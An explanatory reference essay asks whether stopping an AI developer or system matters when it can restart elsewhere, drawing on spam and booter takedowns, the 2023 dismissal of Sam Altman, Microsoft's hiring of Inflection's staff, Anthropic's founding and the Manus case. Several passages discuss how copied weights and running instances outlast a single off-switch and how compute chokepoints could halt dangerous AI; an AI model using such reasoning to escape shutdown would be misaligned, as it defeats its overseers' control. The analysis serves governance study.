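# Does Stopping an AI Developer or AI System Matter if It Can Start Again Elsewhere?

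## What a stop has to remove

Control over artificial intelligence often means having the power to stop someone or something. A board can dismiss an executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. A cloud provider can drop a customer, a government can order a model offline, and an operator can switch off a misbehaving program. How much these acts constrain their targets depends largely on whether the targets can start again elsewhere.

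If someone unplugs a computer that holds the only copy of a program, the program can't run until the power comes back, and if someone wipes the disk, it can never run again. South Korea's government lost data in roughly this way in September 2025, when a battery fire at a data centre in Daejeon took down 96 government systems. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of them had backups. The other system, G-Drive, held 858 terabytes of officials' work files. Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the government concluded it could hardly recover these files because they had no backup.

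In January 2026 Thinking Machines, an AI startup led by Mira Murati, fired its cofounder Barret Zoph. OpenAI announced the same day that it had hired Zoph and two of his colleagues, and said the talks had been going on for weeks, The Information reported. Within a day at least two more researchers were reportedly leaving, one of them for OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion, but that did not keep them there. Unlike the fire, which destroyed the only copy of something, the firing took away an employer when another was already available.

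Here, a *stop* is any act meant to end a party's activity, whether by dismissal, removal, withdrawal, seizure or shutdown. The fire was an accident, so strictly it does not count. A *host* is whatever the party needs in order to operate, such as an employer, a cloud provider, a server or a jurisdiction. *Reconstitution* is when the same party resumes the stopped activity under another host. If a different party takes over the activity, that is *replacement*. The *return time* is the time from the stop until comparable activity resumes.

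Zoph's move to OpenAI was a reconstitution, while anyone who takes up Zoph's old work at Thinking Machines is a replacement. Which one matters depends on the purpose of the stop. A company that fires someone for misconduct gets what it wanted if that person stays out of the field, even if a successor does the same job the next week. But a government that wants to end a dangerous line of research fails if a successor continues it.

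A developer trains an AI model by running a vast number of calculations over data. This produces a long list of learned numbers, the model's *weights*, which are stored as a file. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model, and each running copy is an *instance*. *Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres that do the calculating. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, but a single instance can run on relatively little hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that this makes it very hard to find every computer running one. An off-switch on one machine does not stop instances on other machines.

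### What an AI project needs in order to run

Sastry and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs to AI, with skilled people to put them together. A project that also has to keep going from day to day needs rather more:

- People who can build and run the system. They take what they know from job to job.
- Weights. A project that loses its only copy has to train the model again, while one with a spare copy elsewhere has lost very little.
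- Compute, whether the project owns it or rents it.
- Money. For a leading developer the sums are enormous: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. A small group that runs somebody else's published model needs almost none of this.
- Data and credentials, meaning the material to train on and also the passwords, keys and accounts through which the project reaches its servers and its bank.
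- Users, who usually bring in the revenue.
- Legal permission, which may be a licence or a contract, or just the absence of an order forbidding the work.

These differ in how easily anyone can withhold them. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high, data, talent and trained models medium, and algorithms low. Whoever physically holds a chip can disconnect it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at the same time. But people who have downloaded a published file can keep copying it at almost no cost after the original site deletes it. An employer can shut staff out of the building, but civil liberties limit what a government may do about where they work next, a restriction Sastry and colleagues endorse.

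### Scarce and slow to replace

Removing any one of these things stops the activity only until the party replaces it. A stop therefore lasts if it removes something scarce and slow to replace. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from research on email spam.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion spam-advertised web addresses over three months in 2010 and made more than 100 purchases from the sites to find out which suppliers the spammers depended on. They measured the damage from a takedown as the cost of replacing what was taken down plus the income lost in the meantime. By that measure most takedowns did little, because a domain name could cost under $1 in bulk and hosting that resisted complaints could cost as little as $30 a month. Payment was the weak point because three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised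 goods in the study, and the researchers could find no provider willing to open a new merchant account in less than five days.

Choosing a target by concentration alone would have been a mistake. One Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names) had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but there were roughly 900 accredited registrars and switching was easy. Banks willing to work with the sellers were few and slow to replace. The researchers kept placing orders for another four months, and although many sellers changed banks, only one bank was new to the study.

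That argument was a prediction until brand owners and card networks began to attack the payments. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. A seller could replace a suspended domain within minutes for a few dollars. A seller who lost a bank could spend weeks replacing it and lose hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back against refunds. A focused campaign decimated card-funded sales of counterfeit software. In pharmaceuticals, where the campaign was carried out less carefully, some sales programs closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and the survivors developed countermeasures. So it seems that a stop has to both target a scarce resource and cut it off thoroughly.

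The closest AI equivalent to the spammers' three banks is the supply of advanced chips. As of 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produces. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes compute as the main point of intervention, on the current path of AI development, for governments that want to halt dangerous AI work. It also lists tracking the location and affiliation of key researchers, which suggests that a thorough stop would have to cover people as well as chips.

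A developer that loses its data centres cannot train the next leading model, but it, or a thief with a copy of its weights, may still find enough hardware to run the present one. Barnett and colleagues therefore separate restrictions on training from restrictions on running a model, and note that training restrictions matter less once a dangerous system exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* uses "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Little of this exists yet, and Barnett and colleagues judge that most of the plans they reviewed depend on at least some technology that lacks even a working prototype.

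### What a stop achieves when the party returns

A stop that does not last may still be worth making. It can delay the party, reduce its capability, give investigators time, deter others, and put the party's actions on public record. Police action against "booters", websites that sell attacks that flood a target with traffic to knock it offline, has had all five effects to some degree. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest booters. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, tracked what followed.

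Of the 48 sites, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 never did. The returning sites were delayed only briefly, but the seizures still hurt their business, because their new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones had. Worldwide attack volume fell by 20–40% and took about six weeks to recover. The seizures may not have caused all of that drop, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

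The seizures also produced evidence. Visitors to the seized addresses now saw a police notice, and the researchers hosting it logged every visit. Dutch police told booter users in chat channels about the operation, the seized databases and the follow-up to come. In a later round of seizures in December 2024, police identified 300 users for further action. Some operators gave up, and one offered a booter's source code for sale. On the hacking forum that Vu and colleagues studied, the belief that booters were legal had largely disappeared, though it had been common a few years earlier. It is hard to separate the deterrent effect of the seizures from that of the arrests, warning adverts and fake booter sites that police used alongside them.

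Attack volume recovered even though the returning sites stayed small. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters may have taken up the demand, or that users moved to other services and methods. If so, the seizures worked fairly well against reconstitution but badly against replacement. A second wave in May 2023 did worse on both counts, as all 11 seized booters returned and attack volume hardly changed. Perhaps the first wave had already removed the least committed operators.

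### A simple model of repeated stops

The following arithmetic is this reference's own illustration and comes from no source. Suppose that a party is active for D days before each stop and then needs R days to return. One full cycle lasts D + R days, so the share of time for which the party is active is

D / (D + R)

With D = 30 and R = 10, the party is active for 30 days out of 40, or 75% of the time. If the return takes 300 days instead, the share falls to 30/330, about 9%. Faster detection also lowers the share. With D = 3 and R = 10, it is about 23%, even though returning is as easy as before.

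This is why it matters who can easily repeat a stop. Levchenko and colleagues thought that persuading foreign banks to drop spammers would probably take longer than it took the spammers to find new ones. But American card issuers could refuse payments to a blacklisted bank and update the blacklist faster than a spammer could open an account.

The formula measures time online but not visits. A booter that returned after the median 19 hours and then ran until the second wave, 142 days after the first, was online for more than 99% of that period. By this measure the seizure had almost no effect, even though the booter lost most of its visits.

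The formula also treats D and R as fixed, but both sides learn. The median booter needed eight hours to get a newly registered domain working in the first wave and two hours in the second, although Vu and colleagues warn that the samples are too small for a reliable test. Operators also moved some of their domains away from American registrars. The police sped up too. The first wave came four years after the previous big takedown, and the second came less than five months after the first. The formula also doesn't account for replacement, because it follows a single party.

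Its most serious omission is harms that need only one short period of activity. If someone uses a model to design a new pathogen, the design can then spread widely whatever happens to the model, as Sastry and colleagues observe. Similarly, a developer might be active for only 9% of the time and still let its model's weights leak in a single afternoon, after which preventing the model's use becomes very difficult, as Barnett and colleagues note. For harms like these, the share of time active is almost uninformative, and the stop has to come before the first harmful period.

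### Five questions for every case

The cases differ too much for one number to rank them, but the same questions apply to each:

1. What did the stop end: a job, a service, a company, a running instance?
2. What could the party take with it or find again elsewhere?
3. How long did the return take?
4. What did the party lose on the way, in people, users, money or ability?
5. Who could have blocked the return, and did they have a reason to?

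The last of these is easy to overlook because the answer is often someone who had no part in the original stop. In Zoph's case it was OpenAI. Murati reportedly told staff that Zoph was dismissed for "unethical conduct". According to Fortune, Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who announced the hiring, wrote in a memo that OpenAI did not share those concerns. Fortune received no on-the-record response from Zoph or either company.

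## The dismissal of Sam Altman by OpenAI's board, 2023

A little over two years before it hired Zoph, OpenAI came close to losing nearly all its staff to Microsoft. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to accept. Altman was chief executive again by the following Tuesday night.

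### The board's legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can reason as people do, benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than a nonprofit could easily raise, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control, including the power to hire and fire the chief executive. The board's duty was to the mission, and OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a return. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, written while the outcome was still open, pointed out that in practice OpenAI had come to depend on further fundraising, which gave Microsoft leverage.

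Microsoft had no seat on the board and no say over who ran the company, but according to GeekWire, the 2019 agreement gave it approval rights over any merger, dissolution or change of structure. So the board could dismiss Altman on its own, but it probably would have needed Microsoft's consent to sell or wind up the business.

By November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were enough to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever sided with the outsiders.

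### Five days in November

The best evidence about the next five days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026. GeekWire read more than 200 documents from the case, and several of the main participants testified. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claims, and most of the witnesses had something to gain or lose. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

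On Thursday night, the four directors told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday, they told Altman he was dismissed. Murati had told Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The directors said in a short public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

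On Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had an idea. By 8:25 that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday. OpenAI's directors were also considering a merger with Anthropic. The Information reports Sutskever's later testimony that Anthropic at first expressed excitement about the merger, which might have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI. The two companies did not merge.

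On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices on a visitor's pass while executives and investors pressed the directors to resign. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night, *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team.

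On Monday, OpenAI employees published a letter to the board threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated him and Brockman. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* reproduces the letter and reports that 505 of 770 employees signed it at first. By evening more than 700 had signed, according to Jones (2023) in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed too.

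On Tuesday, Altman negotiated his return with the board while texting Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, as GeekWire reported when the names became public. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss him left. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

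### What Microsoft could and could not supply

Microsoft was one of the few companies that could credibly promise to hire 770 people over a weekend, because it already had much of what OpenAI ran on. It had built OpenAI's supercomputers, supplied its cloud computing, and held a licence to use and sell its technology. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft also had the right to place 20 of its own full-time employees inside OpenAI. Windows Central quotes Nadella's claim that Microsoft could carry on the work itself if OpenAI disappeared, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

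Microsoft could also afford to hire OpenAI's staff. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated that absorbing the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity (the part of their stake they had not yet earned). *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* traces the figure to text messages from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, who put it at $29 billion with Sutskever's stake included. On Tuesday Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised to match the compensation of every employee who resigned. By then most of the staff had signed the letter, which mentions an assurance of jobs but not of matching pay.

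Nadella made Microsoft sound less self-sufficient under oath. He testified, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI for the core technology. So Microsoft probably had no second supercomputer idle for a new laboratory. It would have had to take computing capacity from its own teams or from OpenAI, which it was still publicly promising to support. If OpenAI had collapsed, its share would have become free, but if it had survived in a weakened state, it would have competed with the new laboratory for the same chips.

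Microsoft's licence also had a gap. Under the terms at the time, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft could not be sure of winning OpenAI's customers either. Axios' *3 reasons why the OpenAI meltdown matters* reported that some were already contacting Anthropic, Google and Cohere. A Fortune (2023) newsletter argued that regulators might have seen the hiring of OpenAI's whole staff as a kind of merger.

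### The employees' money

OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their stakes to Thrive Capital and possibly other investors, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to end in early December, and nobody had yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman and noted that employees stood to lose under the Microsoft plan too. The stakes were rights to a share of future profits rather than ordinary shares, and SemiAnalysis estimated that they were going to be worth $10 million or more to key employees.

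For an employee with a stake to sell, then, the best outcome was Altman's return to OpenAI, and signing the letter was an easy way to make that more likely. A job at Microsoft was the fallback, and until Tuesday nobody had publicly said what it would pay. These incentives make the letter weaker evidence of what the employees would have done if the board had refused. They don't show that the employees acted mainly for money. In the letter, the employees complained that the directors were incompetent and had never produced written evidence for their allegations.

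### Was the board's power empty?

Some observers concluded within days that the dismissal could achieve little. Understanding AI expected it to shift power over AI to companies like Microsoft and Google without doing much to slow the technology down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which had interviewed the Cornell professor Sarah Kreps, suggested that fast commercialisation might simply move out of OpenAI. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

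1. The staff would have moved to Microsoft.
2. Microsoft could have equipped them.
3. The work would therefore soon have resumed.
4. So dismissing Altman constrained nothing.

The case for (1) looks strong, since about nine in ten employees signed. Some researchers had resigned on Friday before there was any offer, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. But the signatories had only threatened to leave. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", and then that they would do so imminently unless the board met their terms. The board met most of those terms, so nobody found out how many would have left.

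They might also have gone to different places. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to hire OpenAI researchers who resigned, and Siegler reports that the leaders of Google and Meta were calling Altman and Brockman. Nadella evidently took this possibility seriously, as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* quotes him describing how he wanted to "hang on to the band". OpenAI would probably have lost a large part of its staff, but it is much less certain that they would have joined Microsoft as one team.

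As for (2), Microsoft could almost certainly have kept running and selling the existing models. It could have equipped the team to train the next model only if it could free enough computing capacity quickly enough.

Because the move never took place, (3) depends on a guess about how long restarting elsewhere would have taken. The only interval anyone can measure is the four and a half days or so that Altman spent out of his job, which shows how quickly the board gave way, not how quickly a laboratory can restart somewhere else. Hundreds of people would have needed contracts, accounts, code and machines, which might have taken weeks or most of a year.

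Even if (1) to (3) were all true, (4) would not follow, because (4) also depends on what the directors were trying to do. Toner testified that there was no single cause. Fortune (2026) reports that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Shear wrote that he had looked into the reasons before taking the job, and that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. If the directors mainly wanted to rid the nonprofit of a chief executive they could not oversee, Altman's move to Microsoft would have achieved that, though with terrible consequences, but if they wanted to slow the development of AI, they would probably have failed.

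According to the employees' letter, the directors told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That reasoning is easier to follow if the work ends with the company than if the same people continue it at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner's testimony fits this reading. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes her saying that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She also said that it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Microsoft's offer therefore limited the board's power even though nobody had moved, because the directors had to decide based on what they expected to happen.

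### The board's silence

Another explanation for the defeat is that the directors never told anyone why they had acted. The employees complained of this in their letter. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer from the board, and he came to suspect jealousy or miscommunication. Yet the directors had a report by Sutskever that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". If they had published its substance on Friday, some employees might have hesitated, and Microsoft might have been slower to offer Altman a laboratory.

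Sutskever's behaviour counts against this. He knew the allegations as well as anyone, but still signed the letter once a mass departure looked likely. He testified that he signed because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. Employees were angry and threatening to resign on Friday and Saturday, before Microsoft had announced anything, so its offer did not cause the revolt, but it did give them somewhere to go together. The board might have faced a smaller revolt if it had explained itself, and it might have outlasted a large one if its staff had had no obvious place to go.

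### What the dismissal changed

Altman lost his seat on the board until 2024 and had to accept an investigation overseen by Taylor. The directors who had dismissed him lost more, since three of the four were off the board within the week. At the trial, Musk's lawyers stressed that the old board had included people with expertise in AI safety and governance, while Nadella said that he had proposed "mostly general business leaders" because he did not think safety was the challenge. Sutskever left the company in May 2024, and shortly afterwards OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which researched how to control very powerful AI. It is unclear how much the dismissal contributed to either event.

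Microsoft was the company best placed to make the dismissal last, as it could have declined to hire Altman, but it had little reason to decline. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023) reports that Nadella thought Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. He later testified that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave for a competitor.

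### Could the staff do it again?

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the for-profit company and Microsoft owns 27%. Taylor, who chairs the board, testified that the nonprofit's directors still control the company, so their legal power over the chief executive is probably much the same as in 2023.

The new structure doesn't stop employees from leaving together, and California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. If anything, leaving has become easier. In May 2024 former employees revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements put their vested equity, the part they had already earned, at risk. Employees leaving together in November 2023 might have faced those terms. Fortune (2024) quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI had never taken back any vested equity and should never have had such terms in its documents.

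The larger changes are in what another company could offer. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now run through 2032, and OpenAI's board can no longer end them by declaring that it has achieved AGI, so a team that left for Microsoft could still work with familiar technology. But OpenAI now rents computing power from several suppliers, including Amazon under a $38 billion contract, so it might survive a break with Microsoft that would have crippled it in 2023.

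Hiring everyone would also cost far more than in 2023. Luciano-Adams put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, about ten times the price in the 2023 share sale. If the cost of matching employees' stakes rose in proportion, Microsoft's $25 billion would become roughly $250 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI has issued new shares to investors since then, but very few companies could promise anything close to it over a weekend. Employees also have more to lose if OpenAI collapses, so they may be more willing to threaten a board that puts the company at risk, but less likely to carry out the threat.

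## Teams that move from one company to another

Microsoft did not get OpenAI's staff in 2023, but four months later it hired nearly all the staff of Inflection AI, a startup of about 70 people that made a chatbot called Pi. The hires, which Microsoft announced on 19 March 2024, included two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Nobody had ordered Inflection to stop. But because the team did move and the dates are public, the case provides a return time, which the OpenAI episode could not.

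### What moved and what stayed

Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* breaks this down into $620 million for a licence to Inflection's models and around $30 million for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring. Inflection used the licence fee to pay some of its investors 1.5 times what they had put in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (2024).

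The licence was not exclusive. Inflection kept its intellectual property, Pi, Pi's users and its latest model, Inflection-2.5. In *The new Inflection* (2024), the company introduced a new chief executive, Sean White, and said it would focus on building custom models for businesses. But it had lost the people who knew how its systems worked. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later investigated the deal. Its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes an agreement under which Microsoft lent some of them back to Inflection to provide technical support during a transition period.

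Some of the computing power moved too. The CMA found that Microsoft had acquired computing clusters, and Verdict relayed a report that the smaller Inflection wanted to offload capacity. By August 2024, Inflection was limiting free use of Pi to reduce the load on its chips. Pi was still running a year after the move, but an interviewer for Tech Brew (2025), speaking to White, described the company as no longer trying to build leading next-generation models by then.

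### Six months to a product, seventeen to a model

The team's first big product at Microsoft was a redesign of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Suleyman presented it in Microsoft's *An AI companion for everyone* (2024) on 1 October 2024, just over six months after the move. The new division took much longer to produce a model, even though it had about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the training. On 28 August 2025, 17 months after the move, Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* announced MAI-1-preview, the first foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that the division had trained from start to finish. Just before leaving Inflection, the team had released a model that it said approached GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, using 40% as much training compute.

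Part of the delay came from the new host's contract with OpenAI. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, the contract barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train. The two companies lifted the ban in October 2025. A year later Microsoft had a much larger model, MAI-Base-2. Suleyman told employees that it beat the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and used a quarter of the training compute, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026).

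The Inflection team was not solely responsible for that. Microsoft had also recruited from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and by August 2026 Ali Farhadi, who came from the Allen Institute for AI, was leading its superintelligence team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). So 17 months is the best estimate for the original group, though it probably overstates how long they would have needed at a host with no such contract.

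### Can a hired team count as an acquired business?

Microsoft had not bought Inflection, so it was unclear whether merger law applied. British law lets the CMA review a deal that brings two "enterprises" under common control, and defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. Buying equipment or hiring people on the open market does not normally qualify. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had obtained a working business or only some of what it would need to build one.

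Microsoft argued that it had hired individual people and licensed technology from Inflection, rather than acquiring a business. It said that each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept an offer, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that some employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. It also said that Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and controlled its future, and that the licence was meant to let Microsoft's new staff use what they knew without being sued.

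The CMA disagreed. It looked for "economic continuity", meaning that the old activity carries on under the new owner, and found it in the development of AI products for consumers. Microsoft gained a group with established projects, shared know-how and habits of working together, which it would not have got by hiring 70 strangers. The CMA also pointed out that models and chatbots go out of date quickly, so the team that develops them is the core of the business and may count as an enterprise even without a licence. It did not accept that the hires were separate decisions, because Microsoft made its offers only after Inflection had agreed to waive its claims.

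The CMA then cleared the deal. Pi had at most 5% of visits to chatbot sites in the UK, and rivals saw it as little threat. The precedent matters more than the result, because a regulator could use the same reasoning against the mass hiring of a leading laboratory's staff. But the CMA decided on 4 September 2024, more than five months after the team had moved. A regulator that objected at that stage could challenge the licence or the computing contracts, but British courts cannot order people to return to their old employer.

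### Anthropic's founders left without a licence

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and had no right to take its code or weights. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020 with several colleagues, including people who had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. In May 2021 Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. In December 2021, about a year after Amodei left, it published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which describes experiments on models with up to 52 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

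Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, in March 2023, 27 months after the departures, though it had held back an earlier version in 2022. Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main competitors, so the departures harmed OpenAI much more than the loss of a few researchers alone would have.

Surprisingly, Anthropic's founders produced a large model in less time than Inflection's team, with less money and no licence. The comparison is rough, because models in 2021 were smaller and publication dates don't show when training finished. Still, it suggests that experienced people can build a large model without their old files if they have chips and nobody limits what they may train.

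### What travels in people's heads

A researcher who changes jobs remembers which experiments failed, what mixture of data worked, and how to tell when a training run is going wrong. Much of this never appears in a paper. Nobody can memorize the weights of a model like MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion of them. The datasets and most of the code also stay at the old company, as do the many small adjustments that keep a particular cluster of chips running.

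*Tacit knowledge* is sociologists' term for skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with American bomb designers to argue that such skill is essential to designing nuclear weapons. They argued that the world could, in a sense, "uninvent" the bomb if design work stopped for long enough and the designers retired without training successors. Future builders would then have to reinvent much of the craft, because the documents left behind would not be enough.

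Their historical evidence is that later bomb projects were slow even with good information. The laboratory at Los Alamos took 27 months from opening to the first test in July 1945. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviets did not test one until August 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took more than five years from deciding to build a bomb to its first test in 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so these intervals reflect more than the difficulty of acquiring tacit knowledge.

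An American experiment in the 1960s suggests otherwise. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design, though they never had to build it. In *A World without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling gave a different reason to doubt that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. He argued that governments that gave up their bombs would expect others to rebuild in a crisis, and would therefore keep plans and people ready to do the same. If so, the skill would not die out.

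Which view is right depends on whether anyone keeps practising. When a single AI laboratory closes, its competitors keep practising, and they already know most of what its staff know. The knowledge of how to train models could be lost only if every laboratory stopped for years. Even then, anyone with a saved copy of the weights could run the old models without knowing how to train new ones, whereas someone with documents describing a bomb would still have to build it.

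### Non-competes, trade secrets and garden leave

A *non-compete* is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. California, where most of the leading American laboratories are based, has refused to enforce nearly all non-competes since 1872. The main exception is for people who sell a business. Since 2024, state law has also treated them as void wherever the employee signed them, so a laboratory cannot easily avoid the rule by writing the contract in another state.

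Under trade-secret law, an engineer may join a competitor immediately but may not bring confidential files or use the former employer's secrets there. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files before he left Google's self-driving car project in 2016, and he soon joined Uber. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber and settled for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month sentence, but the president pardoned him before he had served it.

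Trade secret law is much weaker against know-how that employees remember than against files they download, because downloads leave records. Some American states let a judge block an employee from taking a new job on the ground that they would inevitably disclose secrets in it. California's courts reject that argument. Companies still worry about lawsuits, which fits Microsoft's explanation for buying the Inflection licence.

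An employee on *garden leave* remains employed and paid during a notice period but is given no work, and may not start elsewhere until the period ends. The practice is common in Britain. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was holding some staff to paid restrictions of up to a year. AI techniques date quickly, as the CMA described, so a year can make much of what someone knows obsolete. In California, an employee can usually resign and start the new job immediately.

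### Manus and the state that wanted its founders back

Governments have stronger tools than employers, and China used several on Manus. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as web research without step-by-step instructions. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, it turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The product continued under Singapore's jurisdiction, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it in late December for around $2 billion.

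On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April China's main economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the purchase, The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports. Meta was American and Manus was Singaporean, so Beijing's clearest leverage was probably over the founders.

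Meta had owned Manus for four months by then, and Gordon's *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (2026) noted that it was not clear how anyone could reverse a completed deal. In June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). The same month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan by early backers, including the Chinese company Tencent, to buy Manus back for $2 billion and perhaps reincorporate it in China. In August Manus told some users it would delete everything they had generated since 29 December, the date of the sale. By early September Manus was independent again under its original founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after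 Meta deal collapses* (2026).

The order separated Manus from Meta a little over four months after China issued it. It did not end the activity, and most users could keep working throughout. It also could not take back whatever Meta's engineers had learned from their new colleagues between December and June. China had done nothing to prevent the earlier move to Singapore. Founders planning something similar may conclude that they should leave China before they have built anything the government would want to stop, and not return.

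### How often staff move

The *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, uses public professional profiles to estimate how many recruits were still at each company two years after joining. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. The figures cover only recent recruits, and they are approximate because people update their profiles late or not at all.

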